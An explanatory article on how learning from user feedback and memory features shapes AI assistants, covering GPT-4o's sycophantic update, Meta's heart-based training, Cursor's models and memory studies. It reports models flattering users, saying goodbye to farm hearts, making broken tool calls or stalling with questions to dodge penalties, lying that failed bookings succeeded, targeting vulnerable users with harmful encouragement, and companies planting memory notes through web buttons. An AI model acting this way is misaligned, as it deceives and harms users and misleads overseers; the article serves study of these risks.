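A model that learns from its users' reactions can get worse even if nobody tries to sabotage it, because people sometimes prefer worse answers and training makes those answers more common. In April 2025, this helped make GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew an update within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

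### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

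The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings had probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not estimate how much each change had contributed. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), it had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

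The new thumbs-up signal can't be the whole explanation. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the company added the signal, and it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Something else in the model's training had presumably already been rewarding agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an even older version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

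Users' reactions also helped OpenAI decide which version to release. It had built many candidates and tried the best few on a small share of users. According to four employees, users preferred the winning version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

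OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It had used their approval both in training the model and in testing the result, and a test of what people like won't show whether they like flattery too much.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as sycophancy block a release even when the numbers look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously, try some models on volunteers first and announce even small updates. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. The company was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, and it still tracked whether people came back.

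OpenAI also kept learning from users through a router, which chooses whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include users' preferences and when they switch models. The router could learn to choose the wrong model, but it can't learn to write flattery because it doesn't write the answers.

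### How much weight approval can have

In the business-plan example, the flattering answer scored higher once thumbs-ups had more than two sevenths of the weight, but that threshold depends on the scores. Suppose a user asks whether a first novel is ready for publishers. A candid answer that lists the problems with the plot scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on a signal that predicts users' ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 − 0.3*w* and 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. In general, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the candid answer's lead on the primary signal and *b* is the flattering answer's lead on the user signal.

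The threshold therefore differs between subjects. When a user asks who was to blame for a quarrel with a friend, the primary signal may barely favour the candid answer. If the candid answer leads by only 0.1 on that signal, and the flattering answer still leads by 0.4 with users, flattery wins once *w* exceeds 20 per cent. A company that set *w* at 30 per cent would get a model that was candid about novels but flattered users about their quarrels. The company could easily miss the problem if it tested the model mostly on questions with clear answers.

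Two changes to training can also combine to cause a problem that neither would cause alone. With the user signal alone, at *w* = 0.3, the candid comment on the novel still leads by 0.71 to 0.62. Suppose a second change adds 0.1 to the score of flattering answers. Without the user signal, the candid comment would still lead by 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering comment wins by 0.72 to 0.71. OpenAI described this kind of interaction. Real scores vary from answer to answer, so flattery would become more common gradually.

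### Meta's hearts

Meta has published measurements of a similar trade-off. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give an answer a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying the weight on predicted hearts.

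| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts as a share of the total weight | 0 | 9% | 23% |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. They gave hearts to only about one answer in a thousand, so a 28 per cent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Everyone who used the aggressive version, including the great majority who never give hearts, got answers that this model rated less helpful. Han and colleagues say their method maintains helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their results.

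The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

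This chatbot steered conversations toward an end, whereas critics often worry that training on approval will produce one that keeps people talking. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, but that correlation didn't mean earning more hearts would bring people back. Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only if the answer also scores well on helpfulness.

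The reward model also learned little about accuracy from the hearts. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. The biggest increases in hearts came in role play, relationship support and companionship, where answers are hard to check.

### Code that users keep

Programmers can usually check an answer by running it. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests code as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simple version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then:

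expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. Tab's 21 per cent drop in suggestions and 28 per cent rise in acceptance rate roughly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while rejecting fewer. A simple count of accepted suggestions would probably have missed this improvement.

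Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

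Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's attempts to game its training are harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because real users want to get something done and object when it fails, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible for code, where a programmer can see that a file hasn't changed. Relying on users to object worked less well for ChatGPT, whose test users liked being flattered.

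Accepted code is therefore a safer signal than approval, but people can accept bad code too. In the poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the insecure code worked, so a programmer who checked it only by running it might well have kept it.

Replacing the user with an automatic test doesn't solve this either. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on tasks where it had to rewrite deleted features and pass the existing tests. Random Chaos reports that the model instead recovered information about the deleted code from leftover cache files and compiled programs. Cursor also points out that testing the outcome of a long task gives little information about which step failed. For some questions, such as whether a user should forgive a friend, no such test exists.

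### Learning which users to mislead

Flattery that reaches everyone is fairly easy to notice, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn to mislead only the people who would reward it for doing so. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained the Llama model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

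In one test, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy test, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in people who wanted to hear that their plans were fine.

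Williams and colleagues then changed the setup so that most of the therapy users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users by how they described themselves. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Averages hide this kind of behaviour. If the model misled all of those users and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would find an average of one bad conversation. Comparing ratings would help even less, since the misled users would be counted as satisfied. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

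The countermeasures also worked less well than the researchers had hoped. Adding general safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

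These experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users do this. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings were sometimes unrealistic. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion weights.

Research with people and products has supported part of the argument. A study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate its answers. The GPT-4o update and Meta's hearts then showed that training on users' reactions can make a real product more eager to please. But neither OpenAI nor Meta reported a model that had learned to target vulnerable users. Meta broke down its results by type of conversation, not by type of user.

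There can be many vulnerable users even if they are too small a share of all users to affect an average much. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These figures don't show that the model singled anyone out, or that training on ratings caused the crises.

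Private chats make targeting easier because people describe themselves in them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A public account's old posts may reveal just as much as a private chat, but other people can see the model's replies.

### What other people can notice

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why a gradual change in a private chat is hard to notice. Anyone can copy a single dangerous answer and inspect it. But suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, while together they make other explanations harder to consider. This creates a problem for training because the person's later messages partly reflect what the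 chatbot said earlier, yet the company may treat them as independent evidence of what users want.

Public complaints can interrupt such a loop. GPT-4o did well in private tests, but users complained about its flattery after the release, and they were right. OpenAI's most vocal users noticed the flattery immediately because it was extreme and everyone got it. They would have had more trouble spotting a model that flattered one user in fifty.

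The public doesn't always ask for candour, though. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users said that it felt cold and that the change was like losing a friend. OpenAI then announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback. The announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The thread's author complained that "Great question!" was now turning up where it hadn't before.

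Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Complaints and usage figures can influence a model through managers' decisions, even if the company never trains on conversations.

### How a loop spreads through public text

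Rolling back a model stops it from producing more bad answers, but it doesn't remove those already on the web. If Grok posts a memorable false claim on X, other users may repeat it, journalists may quote it, and several companies may later collect the posts and articles as training text. Answers from private chats can spread this way only if someone publishes them.

Models can get worse after training on text that models wrote, a problem called model collapse. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work on it by Shumailov and colleagues. One reason is that rare information can disappear. Suppose one in every 100 texts by a model mentions an unusual tenants' right. If a company trains a new model on 100 of these texts, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, a later model trained only on the new model's writing could not recover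 it. Keeping the original human texts in the training data would prevent the loss in this example.

Qiu and colleagues focus mainly on what happens when people and a model keep learning from each other. For example, 100 tenants might each vaguely suspect that they can't appeal a notice to leave. A chatbot learns this from their conversations and repeats it to them. They take the answer as independent confirmation and become more certain, and the chatbot learns from their increased certainty in its next update.

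In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 users and one AI try to estimate the same number. The users keep making honest but imprecise measurements of it. The AI combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result, which the users add to their own evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, the whole group eventually settles on a false value when:

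(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is roughly the factor by which borrowed confidence grows each time it goes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both levels of trust at 0.09, it is 0.81, so the borrowed confidence fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, so early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them.

The condition looks easy to meet on a service with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may fall as the group grows. If the company reduced each user's influence so that all users together counted as one person, the left side would equal λ₂. The group would then settle on a false value only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

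Users in this model never talk to one another. If they did, as in a public thread, and trusted what they heard, the loop could only become stronger, because they would hear the same opinions from more people and count them again each time. Ten people repeating what Grok told them would add confidence but no new evidence. Bystanders help if they bring evidence that didn't come from the chatbot, for example by reading the tenancy law themselves.

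Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy played an expert whose views came from the group, though the group didn't know this. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the same model played both the public and the expert, and nobody received new evidence, so real people might not converge like this.

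Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, where they measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety took a downward turn at all three switches to a newer GPT version for which they had data. Over the whole period, however, it fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed downwards after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant.

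Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might have changed what people used the chatbot for, which could explain a drop without any feedback loop through training. The analysis also assumes that WildChat resembles ordinary ChatGPT use, which is doubtful given how different WildChat's users were from Copilot's. They suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised experiments. A company could, for example, keep a random group of users on an old version and see whether their views stayed more varied than those of people who received each update.

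## What happens when an assistant remembers each user

A feedback loop can form without training. If an assistant has a memory feature, what a user tells it today changes its answers next week, and those answers affect what the user says after that. The shared weights stay the same, so other users get the same answers as before.

### How a memory feature works

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps. The system extracts information from past conversations, stores it outside the model, retrieves whatever seems relevant to a new request and adds it to the model's context. Commercial assistants often skip the retrieval step. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a fixed set of notes about the user at the start of each conversation, judging by instructions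 that outsiders have extracted from them.

Suppose the tenant mentions working night shifts while asking for help with a letter, and the assistant saves a note of this. A week later the tenant asks for an exercise plan. The model receives the note along with the request and suggests a run when the shift ends at seven. The tenant replies that it ends at six and that the warehouse has a gym for staff. The assistant can now store that the tenant works at a warehouse, which the tenant might never have mentioned if the assistant hadn't planned the run around a night shift.

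Users can ask for a note with a phrase such as "remember this", but an assistant can also write one unasked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how to tell the two apart by checking the user's previous message for such phrases. ChatGPT writes a note when it classifies something as useful for future conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) collected 2,050 notes from ChatGPT histories that people had obtained under European data protection law and donated.

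A memory feature can also learn from reactions. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, store preferences as notes, such as one to show each step when solving algebra. For each request, their system ranks a user's notes by this score:

score = relevance to the request + (user's vector · note's vector)

The user's vector is a list of numbers that represents which notes have worked for that person. Multiplying it by a note's own numbers gives a bonus to notes that resemble the successful ones. Suppose the note about algebra has a relevance of −0.9 and a note about short answers has −0.5. A bonus of 0.6 would raise the algebra note to −0.3, so it would rank above the note about short answers.

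After each answer, the system looks for words such as "thanks" or "redo" in the user's next message and adjusts that user's vector without changing the chat model. In tests with simulated users, the system matched a strong alternative on task completion and required less effort from users. But it could also mistake politeness for success, as Kongsilp's models did when customers thanked them for failed purchases.

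### How the loop can reach the shared model

What an assistant remembers about one user can still affect others if the company later trains on the chats or the notes. Hao and colleagues trained the small model that writes their system's notes on 564,000 examples, some of them from WildChat and LMSYS. The people whose chats are in those collections therefore influenced how the system takes notes on everyone else.

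Memory can also affect training through ratings. Suppose the assistant remembers that the tenant likes bold dates, uses them in a translation and gets a thumbs-up. If the training example includes the note, the model can learn to use bold dates for people who like them, much as RLHI does with its personas. If the company removes the note to protect the tenant's privacy, the example would instead teach the model to use bold dates in ordinary translations. A false belief in a note could spread in the same way, because the training data would contain the resulting answer but not the note that led to it.

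### How remembering leads people to reveal more

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested whether an assistant with memory gets more personal information out of its users without trying to. The researchers took 300 profiles from US census survey data, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person in 80 conversations, asking for ordinary help.

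Four models each served as the assistant and wrote a summary after every conversation. The assistant could read its earlier summaries in one condition but not in the other, though they were saved in both. Every five conversations, the model tried to infer the 24 attributes from every summary saved so far. The table gives the share it got right at the end, which Kaneko and colleagues call leakage. They gave less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income.

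| Assistant | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

Most of the leakage therefore came from storing summaries. Some attributes are also easy to guess because they have only two possible values. Letting the assistant read the summaries added 5 to 8 percentage points, but it also improved the answers. For Qwen and DeepSeek, average helpfulness rose from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and consistency with earlier conversations rose from 3.2 to 4.5.

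The extra disclosures began only after the assistant had replied. Users' opening messages revealed about as much whether or not the assistant had memory, but 18.5 per cent of their later messages revealed an exact attribute when it did, compared with 12.1 per cent when it didn't. The assistant often mentioned or assumed something from an earlier conversation, and the user confirmed it or didn't dispute it. In either case, the next summary could record it again.

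To test whether this process compounds, Kaneko and colleagues removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten conversations. If each mention affected only the user's next message, first disclosures of an exact value should have fallen by about 9 per 1,000 attributes. They fell by 21, from 58 to 37, because each prevented disclosure also prevented later mentions that would have built on it.

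### Why correcting or refusing didn't end the loop

The assistants' guesses could also be wrong. About 3 per cent of replies carried forward a false detail from an earlier conversation, and users corrected only 31 per cent of these details. The assistants recorded 45 per cent of them again without a correction, and 33 per cent appeared in their next set of guesses.

Correcting a mistake can reveal the truth, as when someone says "I'm not married, I'm divorced". Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran another version in which they instructed users not to state their attributes, and a filter rejected messages that did. These users corrected 3 per cent of false details, and 52 per cent of the false details appeared in the next guesses.

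After a user refused to discuss the subject, the false detail reappeared in 55 per cent of the next guesses, about as often as when the user had ignored it. A refusal could also hint at the answer. When the assistant brought up health insurance, simulated users without it refused to discuss it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had it. If one user in ten were uninsured, a refusal alone would raise the chance that a particular user was uninsured from 10 to 25 per cent. The models also guessed "uninsured" more often after a refusal. This made them right about uninsured people 41 per cent of the time instead of 27, but right about insured people only 71 per cent of the time instead of 90.

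Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them worked much better. For Qwen and DeepSeek, it cut average leakage from 58 to 53 per cent, the same as without memory. Helpfulness didn't fall, and consistency dropped only from 4.5 to 4.2. Removing personal details from users' messages reduced leakage further, to 49 per cent, but consistency fell to 3.3. The provider can therefore weaken the loop more easily than the user can, though anyone who stole the summaries would still learn a lot.

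The main weakness of these results is that a language model played every user in the main experiment, including those who refused. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives. The assistant's memory was on for five conversations, then off for five, and so on. For all eight people, the assistant first worked out more attributes while its memory was on, although they were told not to state any. For seven of the eight, it got at least one attribute right that the person didn't remember stating. The pilot supports the direction of the effect but is too small to show its size.

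### Google DeepMind's five-day experiment

A much larger experiment with real people found weaker effects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version had no information about the user, the memory version received summaries of earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

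The results on information-sharing partly agree with the simulations. People revealed more in every version as the days passed, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster with memory. The average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 in the control version, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This count was also an exploratory measure, not one of the main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. People in the three groups gave similar answers when asked how deep and intimate their conversations had been. Those whose assistant had memory may have shared a little more without noticing, as seven of the eight people in the pilot apparently did.

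After the first conversation, people using either personalised version were less inclined to follow the assistant's advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.41 for the survey version. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions on how to personalise might explain its result. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the survey version.

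During the study, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group didn't show this drop, and ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the control group. This may be because a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a friend than one that recalls yesterday's conversation.

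Personalisation made no detectable difference to many other outcomes. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more competent and useful. Neither personalised version made people more regretful about sharing information, made the chatbot seem creepier or, in a separate test, led people to accept more of its impossible suggestions.

These null results are reassuring about short-term use, but five days may not be long enough for a loop to develop. In the simulations, the gap in leakage generally widened over 80 conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also assigned the topics and told the chatbot not to speculate about users beyond the information it had. That instruction may have suppressed the guesses that helped drive the loop in the simulations.

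### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

OpenAI listed changes to memory among several that may together have made GPT-4o flatter users. Researchers have since measured memory's effect on sycophancy separately. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

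Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full chats, and with a short memory profile based on those chats. The table shows the share of answers that were sycophantic with no background, and the change in percentage points with each kind of background.

| Model | No background | Full chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
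| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the information in it. Length alone can also make a model more sycophantic. Llama's sycophancy rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9 after they read long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1's result shows that a model can use background without becoming more agreeable, at least on these questions.

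Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how a mistaken belief in a user's earlier chat affects a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a related question with a known answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the answer the user's belief implied.

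GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7 per cent of moral questions when it had the whole earlier conversation in its context. When it had notes from three commercial memory systems instead, it changed its answer on 18.1, 34.3 and 41.2 per cent. On science and medical questions the rate rose far less, from 1.1 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent. Memory may therefore do more damage where a model has less firm knowledge to weigh against the user's opinion.

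Much of the problem came from how the systems recorded conversations. Suppose the tenant says that nobody can appeal a notice to leave, and the assistant replies that tenants often can. A system that extracts facts mainly from the user's messages may store the tenant's belief and lose the correction. With Mem0, the system that had the worst effect on GPT-5.2's moral answers, whether the assistant had objected to the user's claim made almost no difference. But when users themselves admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent.

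Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved the model's recall of other facts. Memory can also help when the user is right. With correct beliefs in Mem0's notes, the model correctly answered 87 per cent of the moral questions it had previously got wrong. It apparently gave the user's view a lot of weight, whether true or false.

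Other tests have produced alarming figures that need more cautious interpretation. When Xiang and colleagues placed a false memory directly before factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3 to 52.3 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues reported a median failure rate of 97 per cent across 18 models, but they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. Their result shows that such failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary conversations.

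### Memories that someone else plants

Third parties can also influence what a user's assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to try to plant a preference in the assistant's memory when a user clicked. The planted note might be an instruction to treat a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The user would then get biased recommendations in later conversations, possibly long after forgetting the page.

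Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, so ordinary businesses, and not just hackers, have tried the method. The count covers attempts and doesn't measure how many notes assistants stored or how many recommendations changed.

A planted note works sooner than the property company's false ratings would, but it affects only one account. Its influence could spread if the assistant's developer trained on the resulting chats, where many unconnected users would seem happy to accept the same recommendation. A filter for suspicious accounts might miss this, because the users would be real and sincere.

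### An error that only one person can see

Supporters of memory can argue that mistakes are safer there than in the shared weights. If an assistant wrongly remembers that the tenant can't appeal, other tenants still get the right answer. The provider can delete a note without retraining the model, and so can the user if the service displays it. The user can also delete a false note without revealing the truth, which the simulated users couldn't do.

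The objection is that the person who gets the wrong answer may be the least likely to notice it. The tenant already believes that an appeal is impossible, so an answer that agrees will seem correct. Someone else reading the chat would need to know what the assistant had remembered to see why its answer was misleading. Li and colleagues point out in their comparison with social media that a mistaken assumption can persist in memory just as a useful preference does. If the tenant becomes more pessimistic, it is also hard to tell whether the assistant caused this or only reflected it.

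A mistake in one user's memory stays with that user, but the system's tendency to make that kind of mistake affects everyone. If a system regularly drops the assistant's corrections, it will do so for millions of people, each with a different false belief. Each would see a different wrong answer, so they would have trouble recognising a common cause.

The provider could look for this tendency by having the assistant answer the same questions with and without users' notes, as Jain and colleagues did with their volunteers. It wouldn't need to make anyone's chats public, and it could compare different ways of taking notes before releasing one. Memory is the safer choice when the problem is a single error, since the damage is smaller and easier to undo. That advantage mostly disappears if the memory system itself is flawed, unless the provider runs such tests, because users can't compare accounts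 themselves.
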